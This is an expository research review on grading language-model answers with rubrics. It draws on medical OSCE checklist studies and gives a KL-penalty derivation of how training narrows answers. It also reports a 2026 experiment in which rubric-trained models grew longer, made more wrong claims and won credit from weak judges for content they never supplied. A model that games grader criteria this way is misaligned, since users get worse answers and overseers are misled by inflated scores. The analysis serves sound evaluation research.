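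The most striking gap, which Chen and colleagues cite from JudgmentBench, is between 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for comparing answers in pairs. Required content may not explain all of it, because the two methods differ in other ways. A grader using a rubric normally considers one answer at a time and adds up separate verdicts, while a grader comparing two answers can see both at once and take anything into account. Those differences would remain even if every criterion were a constraint.

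Ties among good answers probably can't explain such a low correlation either. Suppose a task has five answers, and the rubric gives the best four the same score and the worst a lower one. That loses most of the ranking, but the correlation is still 0.71. Unless all five answers tie, which leaves no correlation to calculate, it can only be lower if the rubric scores a better answer below a worse one. So unless tasks have a very large number of answers, or many complete ties count as zero, a correlation of 0.150 implies that the rubrics often put answers in the wrong order.

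Inclusion criteria can cause such reversals when a better answer skips items on the list or a weaker one covers more of them. But badly chosen weights and grading mistakes can cause them too. A fairer test of inclusion criteria would have the same graders score the same legal answers one at a time with a constraint rubric.

The code rubrics of Gerek and colleagues also grade one answer at a time with yes-or-no criteria, and they ranked a passing patch above a failing one about 83% of the time. Grading answers separately can therefore still produce a useful ranking, although telling working code from broken code is probably easier than ranking competent legal answers. On the *PRBench* tasks that *Rubricon* used, the rankings of answers from the same eight models under *Rubricon*'s rubrics and the experts' rubrics had an average correlation of 0.516. So the choice of criteria matters a great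 deal, even when both rubrics are carefully made. Required content could well explain a large part of the JudgmentBench gap, but these results can't establish how large.

### When strict content is right

Some inclusion criteria can't penalise an answer better than the author's, because they require a fact that decides the question. Suppose a client asks whether to sue, and the legal deadline passed last month with no exception available. An answer that doesn't say the deadline has passed is wrong, however well it discusses the rest of the case.

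Qi and colleagues don't count a requirement as rigid if the question itself imposes it, such as exact names for the fields in a data file. They also list a fault called "ungrounded", for rubrics that require the judge to check facts without providing the means to do so. One example is a rubric that says "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices without giving the totals. The experts found this fault in 42.1% of human-written rubrics and 46.7% of machine-written ones. Adding the correct totals would improve that rubric without marking down good answers, because every correct answer must contain them.

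A medical emergency can also justify strict criteria, but only for the essential steps. In a HealthBench case printed in *Rubricon*, someone's friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe. Any good answer must say to call an ambulance. Two models' answers said so immediately, and both also said to use an adrenaline injector if there was one. They scored only 0.208 and 0.338 on the physicians' rubric. They may have lost points for real omissions or mistakes, but scores that low also suggest the rubric included much more than the steps that would decide whether the friend survived. In an emergency, a short answer could be better than one that covers everything in the rubric.

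Strict criteria can also work in legal exams where more than one position is defensible, if each position has its own scoring path, as *SoK* proposes. Suppose a question asks whether an exchange of emails formed a contract, and both answers are arguable. A candidate who concludes that it did would earn points for identifying the breach and working out damages, while one who concludes that it did not would earn points for explaining how the client could recover money already paid. A single checklist with all of these items would penalise both candidates for leaving out analysis that makes no sense given their conclusion.

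A candidate who finds a contract where there clearly was none loses the points for that decision but can still earn the points for a sound analysis of damages. The criteria for each position can still be strict, because they apply only to candidates who have taken it.

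## Do checklists in human examinations mark down experts?

Medical schools argued about checklists long before anyone used them to grade language models. Researchers in medical schools know who the experts are without looking at the scores, which is an advantage most AI studies lack. If students score higher on a checklist than doctors with years of practice, the checklist is probably flawed.

Most of this research concerns the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of stations, spending perhaps 6 to 15 minutes at each. They might interview an actor playing a patient or operate on a model while an examiner watches. With a checklist, the examiner typically ticks off each listed action the candidate performs, such as asking when the symptoms started. With a global rating, the examiner judges the whole performance, often on a five-point scale.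 Many examinations use both. Most checklist items are inclusion criteria, but they usually name actions instead of the content of an answer.

### Experienced doctors with the lowest scores

The best-known evidence against checklists is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working with patients), 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians scored significantly lower than both other groups on the checklists and significantly higher on the global ratings, according to *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Ahmed Mahmoud, 2023).

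The usual explanation is that experts need fewer steps. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, argues that they reach a diagnosis without completing every checklist item. The way examiners write checklists may add to the problem. Experts vary greatly in what they ask a particular patient, so a panel tends to keep only the items everyone accepts. Many of these are routine questions that need no specialised knowledge, such as what medicines the patient takes.

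Chumley also describes two students who see a patient with a headache. Both ask about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggests migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. They get equal credit on the checklist, although a doctor watching could see that the first student's reasoning is much better.

Experts devoted less of their talk to questions than clerks did in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002). Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues classified everything that 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians said in two 15-minute interviews. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. If both groups spoke equally often, the family physicians asked about 12% fewer questions. More of their talk went to things like empathic comments, explanations and summaries, which earn no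 marks on a checklist that only counts questions.

However, those differences were not robust, and only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. Efficient questioning is a plausible reason for the experts' low scores, but this study supports it only weakly. Examiners may also give generous global ratings when they can see that a candidate is an experienced doctor, but that wouldn't explain why the same doctors did badly on the checklist.

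### Checklist scores usually rise during training

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), often cited alongside the 1999 study, found a milder result. They tested 53 surgical residents, who had one to six years of postgraduate training, on eight simulated operations. Two surgeons watched each station. One completed a checklist and then a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

Checklist scores alone explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the first surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The global ratings were also more consistent from station to station (0.89 and 0.85, against 0.79 for the checklists), and completing a checklist first did not make the global ratings more valid. More advanced residents generally scored higher on the checklists, so the checklists did measure training, though less well than the global ratings did.

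Wood and Pugh (2019) questioned how far the 1999 result generalises, noting that it rests on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores.

That is good evidence that checklists can track a trainee's progress. But neither study included experienced physicians, the group whose scores fell in 1999. A checklist could work well while candidates are learning the expected steps, then fail once they are good enough to skip some, which is the stage that matters most for rubrics that grade AI answers.

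Studies of students have the same limitation. Ahmed Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.858 between checklist scores and broader ratings for 71 final-year students. The same examiner gave both scores, which may have increased the agreement. None of the candidates was experienced enough to show the effect Hodges and colleagues reported.

### Fixed procedures and open diagnosis

Chumley suggests that checklists suit tasks with one best method, such as starting an intravenous line, but not diagnosis, where two good doctors may ask different questions in a different order. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* fits this account. It used a 22-item checklist for washing the hands and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. Scores distinguished between three levels of surgical experience, and separated novices from the other two groups especially well.

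Checklist scores also rose with expertise in an ultrasound study by Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*. Forty-five physicians scanned the heart of the same healthy man, and an expert graded the images without knowing who had made them. The correlation with expertise was 0.74 for the checklist and 0.76 for the global rating.

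| Group (15 physicians each) | Median checklist score, out of 440 | Median global rating, out of 5 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 110 | 1 | 35 minutes |
| Cardiology residents | 264 | 4 | 22 minutes |
| Consultants | 307 | 4 | 17 minutes |

The consultants took half as long as the interns and still scored much higher. Every participant had the list of required images throughout the scan, so nobody had to decide what to include. The expert graded several aspects of each image from 1 to 5, with 0 for anything missing, whereas a normal checklist only records whether an image is present. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this may be why their checklist could detect expertise when others had not. Their list names the images that must appear, as an inclusion rubric would, but most of the points depend on how good those images are.

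However, a checklist can fail to separate experts from novices even when the procedure is fixed. Marinescu, Roche and colleagues asked five novice and five expert surgeons to expose blood vessels in an artificial chest (*A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, 2026). The checklist covered nine steps, marked complete or incomplete, with up to 2 more points for overall competence. Novices averaged 9.4 and experts 10.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). On a separate global scale, which rated six aspects of surgical skill, novices averaged 18.9 and experts 23.5 (p = 0.061). The global scale came closer to separating the groups, but ten surgeons are too few to establish that it was better.

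The likely reason is that the novices' scores were already high. They had watched a video and a demonstration of the procedure, and on average they must have completed at least seven of the nine steps. This left experts little room to score higher, even if they did the same steps more skilfully. The scrubbing study had the same problem on a smaller scale. Everyone put on both gloves, so the researchers excluded those two items from their analysis of how well items discriminated.

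In ordinary examinations, too, checklist scores do not consistently agree with global ratings better on fixed tasks than on open ones. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, measured the agreement at 20 stations taken by 93 medical students, using R², which is 1 when one score predicts the other perfectly. Averaging their results by type of station gives 0.61 for the four procedures, 0.56 for the five on taking a patient's history, and 0.71 for the three on managing a patient's treatment. If agreement depended mainly on whether a task had fixed steps, R² should have been much higher for procedures than for managing treatment. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents, the correlation between checklist scores and global ratings was only 0.19, but the checklist had poor reliability, so some of that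 disagreement may come from unreliable marking rather than from experts skipping steps.

### How examiners now write checklists

Newer checklists try to reward judgement as well as thoroughness, some by removing items that don't affect the diagnosis. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), these shorter lists produced more accurate scores than long ones. Their items separated strong candidates from weak ones better (average discrimination of 0.42, against 0.28), and their scores were more internally consistent, even though longer tests are usually more consistent. The study concluded that candidates can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so those items add noise to a measure of clinical reasoning.

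The items' relevance ratings did not differ significantly between the long and short lists, so asking experts whether an item is relevant would not have identified the ones worth removing. Qi and colleagues similarly found that needlessly strict criteria in AI rubrics still looked relevant to a model. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* also notes that people who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much weight to give it, particularly for physical examinations, where tradition and place of training influence opinion.

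*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a further change at the University of Leeds, where the final-year examination groups related actions into larger items, gives the important ones more weight, and allows partial credit. For example, a blood pressure reading within 5% gets full marks, and one within 10% gets some. When the researchers rescored one examination with simple, equally weighted items, the checklist scores agreed less well with the examiners' global grades. The result changed for only 3% of candidates, but for about 30% of those near the pass mark.

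Homer and colleagues argue that critics often have an outdated, tick-box list in mind. They cite a review of 45 studies which concluded that the evidence for checklists was stronger than earlier work had suggested. That seems fair for checklists in general. History-taking may be harder to score this way, since Khan and Khan found that checklists and global ratings agreed less on it than on managing treatment.

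### Written work and preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that no list of criteria fixed in advance can cover every quality that might make a piece of work good. A marker may find an essay outstanding as a whole even though it is not outstanding on each criterion, or find it outstanding on each criterion but not as a whole. If the marker recognises a strength as important only while reading the essay, and it is not on the list, the marker must ignore it or stretch a listed criterion to reward it.

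This is the same problem as the unexpected supplier plan in the delivery example, except that a human marker may be willing to bend the rules, while a model judge that follows its instructions strictly would not. Sadler's argument also applies to general criteria. A list of qualities such as "well structured" and "supported by evidence" doesn't name any content, but it can still leave out the quality that makes a particular essay exceptional.

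Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as Learning?*, focuses more on how criteria affect students. In English colleges and workplace training, teachers gave learners explicit criteria and coached them to meet each one. Torrance accepts that this can help more people gain qualifications, but warns that "criteria compliance" can replace learning. When a tutor breaks the task into items and explains how to satisfy them, the student has less need to work out what a good answer would be.

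Neither paper measured how many excellent essays lost marks or whether students' work became more alike. A study of OSCEs by McIlroy and colleagues, which Mahmoud summarises, gives more direct evidence that candidates adapt to the scoring method. Students who expected a checklist scored better on the checklist and worse on the broader ratings, while students who expected ratings did the opposite. Those expecting a checklist asked many closed questions to gather information, while those expecting ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient.

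The students changed how they treated the patient to suit the way they thought the examiner would score them. They did not become generally better or worse, but judged by their checklist scores alone, they would have seemed to improve.

### What carries over to a trained model

The medical studies do not show that constraint criteria are better than inclusion criteria, because a global rating is a single judgement of the whole performance, not a constraint criterion. The examiner can give credit for anything in the performance. The closest equivalents for AI answers are the overall rating from 1 to 10 that Gunjal and colleagues tried, or a direct comparison between two answers. Scales that rate empathy or communication separately are more like required properties, but they still leave a great deal to the examiner's judgement. None of this supports rubrics made only of prohibitions, since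 a candidate who said nothing would break very few of them.

Regehr and colleagues recommend global ratings when the examiners are experts, but a weak model judge might do better with a checklist.

Time pressure may also make the problem worse for doctors than for language models. In a 15-minute interview, every routine question takes time from something else, so an expert has good reason to skip it. A model can cover another item by adding a sentence, at least when nothing penalises length and the item doesn't contradict the rest of the answer.

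Many OSCE items also concern the steps a doctor takes, while most AI rubrics grade the finished answer. Skipping an unnecessary question is different from leaving useful information out of a reply. The ultrasound study is closer to the usual AI case, because the expert graded the images without seeing how the physicians made them.

McIlroy's result probably carries over best to training with rubrics. Expecting a checklist was enough to make students gather information more thoroughly, and a policy can likewise learn from rewards that covering more items raises the score, without ever seeing the rubric. The policy is also under much more pressure to do so. Students adjust their approach for an examination, but they also have habits and aims from outside it and will soon treat real patients. Reinforcement learning can adjust a model towards the score over thousands of steps, and nothing in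 the training objective counteracts this unless the developer adds another reward or a KL penalty.

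## Why would training on required content make answers alike?

Training with a KL penalty balances raising the score against staying close to the base model. For a given rubric and base model, a short derivation gives the policy that best balances the two. From that policy we can work out how much each form of rubric would narrow the answers if training fully converged.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

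For one question, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy writes it, and $r(y)$ its rubric score. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, and is zero only if the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the optimum:

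$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the result by solving this equation for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when the policy equals $\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory from the 2000s.

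GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare any two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the base model writes the author's delivery plan 100 times as often as the supplier plan, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The constraint rubric gives both plans 8/8, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 whatever $\beta$ is. The inclusion rubric gives the author's plan 8/8 and the supplier plan 1/8. The 0.875 difference multiplies the ratio by about $10^{19}$, so the trained model effectively never writes the supplier plan.

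If the supplier plan scored just 0.092 more than the author's plan, the two would become equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a training method that raises the rewards of rarer good answers by similar amounts. Without such a bonus, a rubric that merely permits the better plan leaves it as rare, relative to the author's, as it was before training.

### What full marks cost

Suppose training enforces full marks, so the policy writes only answers that meet every criterion. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally. The solution removes every answer containing a curse and scales up the probabilities of the rest without changing their relative odds. Likewise, the best policy for a fully enforced rubric is the base model restricted to full-mark answers. The formula above approaches this policy as $\beta$ shrinks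 towards zero.

If a share $\rho$ of the base model's answers already qualify, restricting the policy to those answers makes each one $1/\rho$ times as probable. The restricted policy's distance from the base model is therefore $-\log\rho$. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves this result in a more general setting. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is in bits, and each extra bit means half as many answers qualify.

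Suppose a rubric requires ten items, and each appears in 30% of the base model's answers, independently of the others. Then $0.3^{10}$ of the answers, or about 1 in 169,000, contain all ten, and the distance is 17.4 bits. If the rubric instead has ten prohibitions, each of which the base model already respects 90% of the time, again independently, then $0.9^{10}$ of the answers, or 35%, respect all ten, and the distance is 1.5 bits.

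The distance limits how much else about the answers can change. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are numbered lists. Keeping only a share $\rho$ of the answers can make any feature at most $1/\rho$ times as common, so at most 2.9% of answers could be numbered lists after the ten prohibitions, while all of them could be after the ten requirements. An answer that covers ten set points may well be long and list-like, so selecting for the content may also select for a style that no criterion mentions.

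### When items earn points separately

Most rubrics pay for each item separately and don't insist on full marks. If ten items are worth 0.1 each, an answer's score is a sum, and the exponential turns that sum into a product with one factor for each item. If an item appears in a share $p$ of the base model's answers, its share $p'$ under the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{0.1/\beta}$$

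With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds of including each item rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so the share of answers that include it goes from 30% to about 98%. The table gives the results for several values of $\beta$, with variety measured as the entropy, in bits, of which items appear.

| $\beta$ | Answers with a given item | Answers with all ten | Variety in items | Distance from base model |
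|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 0.0006% | 8.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.2% | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 76% | 6% | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 86% | 1.2 | 16.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 17.4 |

The base model's 8.8 bits correspond to about 450 equally likely combinations of items, and the 1.2 bits left at $\beta = 0.02$ correspond to about two. But light pressure makes the answers slightly more varied, because it raises each item's chance of appearing from fairly low to nearly 50%. Answers become alike only when most of them include most of the list.

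Items that the base model rarely includes can remain uncommon after training, even when they carry the same reward as other items. At $\beta = 0.02$, an item that the base model includes once in 1,000 answers rises to only 13%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a similar point about incentives: when every criterion adds a fixed reward, it is rational to target the ones that are easiest to meet. So even if the author lists a rare insight, the policy may converge first on routine points that it already sometimes includes.

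These values of $\beta$ don't transfer directly to GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In the ten-item example, the base model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so dividing by it makes score differences about seven times as large. The same penalty has much less effect as a result, and even less as the scores become more alike. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO may in practice estimate a different version of the KL divergence. That version has a different optimum, but answers with equal scores still keep their relative odds at that optimum.

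### Base rates matter more than form

The difference between 17.4 and 1.5 bits comes entirely from the assumed rates of 30% and 90%. If the base model adds a needless disclaimer to 70% of its answers, a ban on needless disclaimers contributes 1.7 bits, the same as a required item that appears in 30% of them. Ten such bans would contribute 17.4 bits, while ten required items that the model already includes 90% of the time would contribute only 1.5.

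The argument against inclusion criteria therefore holds only if they have lower base rates than constraints. That seems likely in general, because an author can list many useful points that a typical answer will mostly leave out, while a competent model avoids most kinds of error most of the time. But the gap may be smaller than in the example. Mahmoud and colleagues measured base rates of 27.6% for presence-based criteria and 51.6% for absence-based ones, which would give 18.6 and 9.5 bits for ten independent criteria of each type.

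Rubric writers also choose base rates deliberately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, tell the model that writes their rubrics to aim for criteria that answers fail about half the time. They also warn it against rubrics in which every criterion has the form "the response mentions A". Ten independent criteria with a 50% failure rate add up to 10 bits of constraint, whatever their form. Difficult criteria are useful because the policy learns nothing from criteria that its answers already always meet. Prohibitions that the base model rarely breaks add few bits largely because they require so little change.

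The figure of 17.4 bits also depends on the items being independent. If the same 30% of answers contained all ten items, full marks would take only 1.7 bits. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because a thorough answer tends to include several items.

### Which kind of variety disappears

A policy can move far from the base model without losing much variety, so distance alone doesn't measure how alike its answers become. Full enforcement removes all variation in which criteria the answers meet, a loss of 8.8 bits for the ten required items and 4.7 bits for the ten prohibitions. The two rubrics are much closer by this measure than by distance, which is 17.4 bits for the required items and 1.5 bits for the prohibitions.

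The lost variety differs in value. If the prohibitions are sound, the 4.7 bits cover only which errors an answer contains, and no reader would miss them. The 8.8 bits may include choices that matter, such as which three of ten reasonable measures suit a particular firm. But a mistaken ban on changing suppliers removes good plans, while requiring answers to mention a legal deadline that decides the case removes only bad ones.

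A defender of inclusion criteria could reply that required items leave the rest of the answer free. An answer that covers all ten can still add an eleventh point that nobody foresaw, and can present everything in any order or style. This is correct in the independent case, because the formula changes only how often the listed items appear.

The reply is weaker when space is short. Mahmoud and colleagues limit answers to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rubrics they analysed average about 26 criteria. If each criterion needed its own passage, each would get about 77 tokens, with none left for anything else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduces the reward once an answer passes 4,096 tokens, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets it to zero for any answer over the limit for its task. Even without a limit, a reader can easily miss an unexpected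 finding among ten expected ones. Some items also rule out alternatives, as the warehouse rules out a new supplier if the firm can't afford both.

### Training without a penalty

Many developers train on rubrics with no KL penalty. *Robust Rubric Rewards* and *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) omit it, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses none by default. Mahmoud and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) keep a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01.

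The penalty can hold back learning, which is one reason to drop it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports better results without it after some training. With the penalty, performance on some guidelines, such as giving a detailed and specific solution, got worse as training continued. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a coefficient of 0.04 made the answers more appropriate, but only because the policy almost stopped learning and stayed close to the untrained model.

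Without a penalty, the optimum above no longer describes where training leads. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. If several answers tie, any way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. A policy that always writes the same faultless answer is optimal under a constraint rubric, just as one that always writes the same complete list is optimal under an inclusion rubric. The 17.4 and 1.5 bits are still the minimum a policy must move to get full marks every time, but nothing in the objective stops it from moving further.

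Chance can narrow the range of answers even when they all score the same. Huang and colleagues study a model that repeatedly trains on its own answers, with the same reward for every answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected entropy falls. By chance, each batch contains some answers more often than their probabilities predict. Training makes those answers more likely, and the next batch comes from the altered model. GRPO wouldn't do exactly this, because when every answer in a group scores the same, the advantages are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. But when scores in a group are mixed, which good answers appear and get reinforced still depends on chance.

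Research on other kinds of reward points the same way. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps declining without a KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies often collapse onto a few solutions even when others earn the same or nearly the same reward. So even if a constraint rubric gives many good answers the same top score, training on it can still produce a policy that gives only one of them.

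How much variety a penalty preserves, and how much it lowers the success rate, depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model with penalty coefficients of up to 0.3 on problems with checkable answers. On a task called PantryPlan, the highest coefficient kept the diversity score at 0.931, close to the initial model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same coefficient gave a diversity score of 0.099 and a success rate of 20.7%. Retraining the model on correct solutions it had found earlier raised the success rate on that task to 81.6%, but diversity was even lower (0.039).

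## What happened when models were trained on rubrics made mostly of required content?

The fullest account of such training comes from an experiment Mahmoud and colleagues published in May 2026. After training, their model included more of the required content, as the theory predicts, but its answers also grew much longer. Judges who didn't see the rubric usually preferred its answers from before training.

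### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large public dataset whose creators generated criteria automatically from reference answers. In the four main runs, they trained the model on each subject once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B).

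A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training checked the results afterwards. On a sample of answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The panel helped separate two problems. If all three panel models apply the same rubric and reject a point that the training judge awarded, the judge probably made a mistake. If the panel prefers the trained model when it uses the rubric but the base model when it doesn't, the problem lies in the rubric or in how its points become a score, and better judging won't help.

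To measure judge error, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The mistakes were mostly about whether the answer contained the required content. The judge accepted one half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or mistook a related topic for the specific point. A policy trained with a weak judge can therefore get credit for content it never supplies.

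In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on HealthBench Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its scores from the training judge kept climbing to 72%.

The medical run with the strong judge is therefore the most useful for studying the rubrics themselves. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues below come from that run unless stated otherwise.

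### What the rubrics contained

A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics by what the judge has to check. The table shows each type's share of the total weight in these rubrics and in HealthBench, and how often answers met the training rubrics' criteria before and after training.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Share in HealthBench | Met before | Met after |
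|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific point | 49.4% | 31.6% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a quality of style | 11.3% | 8.6% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 7.8% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something | 5.0% | 14.7% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

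Mahmoud and colleagues classify the first five types as presence-based and the last two as absence-based. In the training rubrics, presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria carry 8.6%, with the rest in neither group. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Under the definitions used so far, however, style criteria are constraints. Counting them as constraints leaves required content with about 79% of the weight in the training rubrics and 67.5% in HealthBench.

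Even 79% is slightly too high, because criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X" leave an answer some choice. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, a HealthBench criterion about explaining that two kinds of skin condition overlap appears under lists. Criteria that require a specific statement are the clearest inclusion criteria, and they alone account for half the weight.

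### What the model learned to include

Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while that of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The result is similar when style is counted as a constraint, with required content rising from about 24% to 41% and constraints from about 53% to 55%.

The fall in absence-based criteria was small because two opposite changes partly offset each other. Answers met the correctness criteria slightly more often but broke more prohibitions, even though obeying a prohibition earned points. The same thing happened when the researchers tested the trained model on HealthBench questions, where satisfaction of prohibitions fell from 73.9% to 69.4%.

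Safety disclaimers improved most, with their odds of appearing rising by a factor of about 4.4, against 1.9 for specific statements. Under the formula in the previous section, the odds of equally rewarded items would rise by the same factor, but the formula treats each question separately. In a real policy, what is learned on one question also affects answers to others. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, while a statement about plasma volume in pregnancy fits very few. Individual disclaimers may also have different weights from individual facts, so the comparison is only rough.

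Another test suggests why specific points were harder for the model. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, as judged by the panel, against 0.25 without it. In the medical run with the weak judge, training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already write most of the required content when told what it was, but it couldn't predict which points an unseen rubric would list. Saying more about everything is a sensible response to that uncertainty and would also explain much of the growth in length.

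Points that a model rarely makes before training can remain rare afterward. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked 391 criteria for 16 health questions while training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub. Before training, the model met 230 of these criteria in at most two of eight answers. After 300 steps of ordinary rubric training, its answers met those difficult criteria 25.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the 100 easiest criteria.

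### Judges without the rubric preferred the base model

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the base model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 of the questions. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when it used the rubric and the base model's when it didn't.

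The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated overall quality lower after training. With the weak training judge, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

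For most questions, the rubric gave the lower score to whichever of two ordinary answers the panel judged better. These are not cases of an answer outdoing the rubric's author, because the preferred answers came from a small model with no rubric training and the reference answers were probably better.

The panel's verdict is open to question because its instructions favored a different kind of answer from the one that training produced. The judges had to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and they also had to rate conciseness. Many patients would presumably share that preference, but a doctor who wants every possible diagnosis might not. No people compared the two sets of answers, so the size of the reversal depends on the judgments of three models given those instructions.

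On HealthBench questions, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. One likely reason is that its answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics. That balance can't explain the smaller loss of quality, because the model had trained on RubricHub either way and the judges rating quality saw no rubric. But it may help explain why the two methods of judging agreed more often on HealthBench (58.5% of untied questions, against 27.8%).

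### More claims, and more of them wrong

On the original medical questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see which criteria went with that growth, Mahmoud and colleagues followed each question through eight checkpoints. They measured every quantity against that question's own average, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would make pooled results misleading. They analyzed length on 500 questions and factual claims on 200. The table shows how each correlated with how well answers met each type of criterion.

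| Type of criterion | Length | Number of claims | Wrong claims | Share of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific point | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Has a quality of style | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
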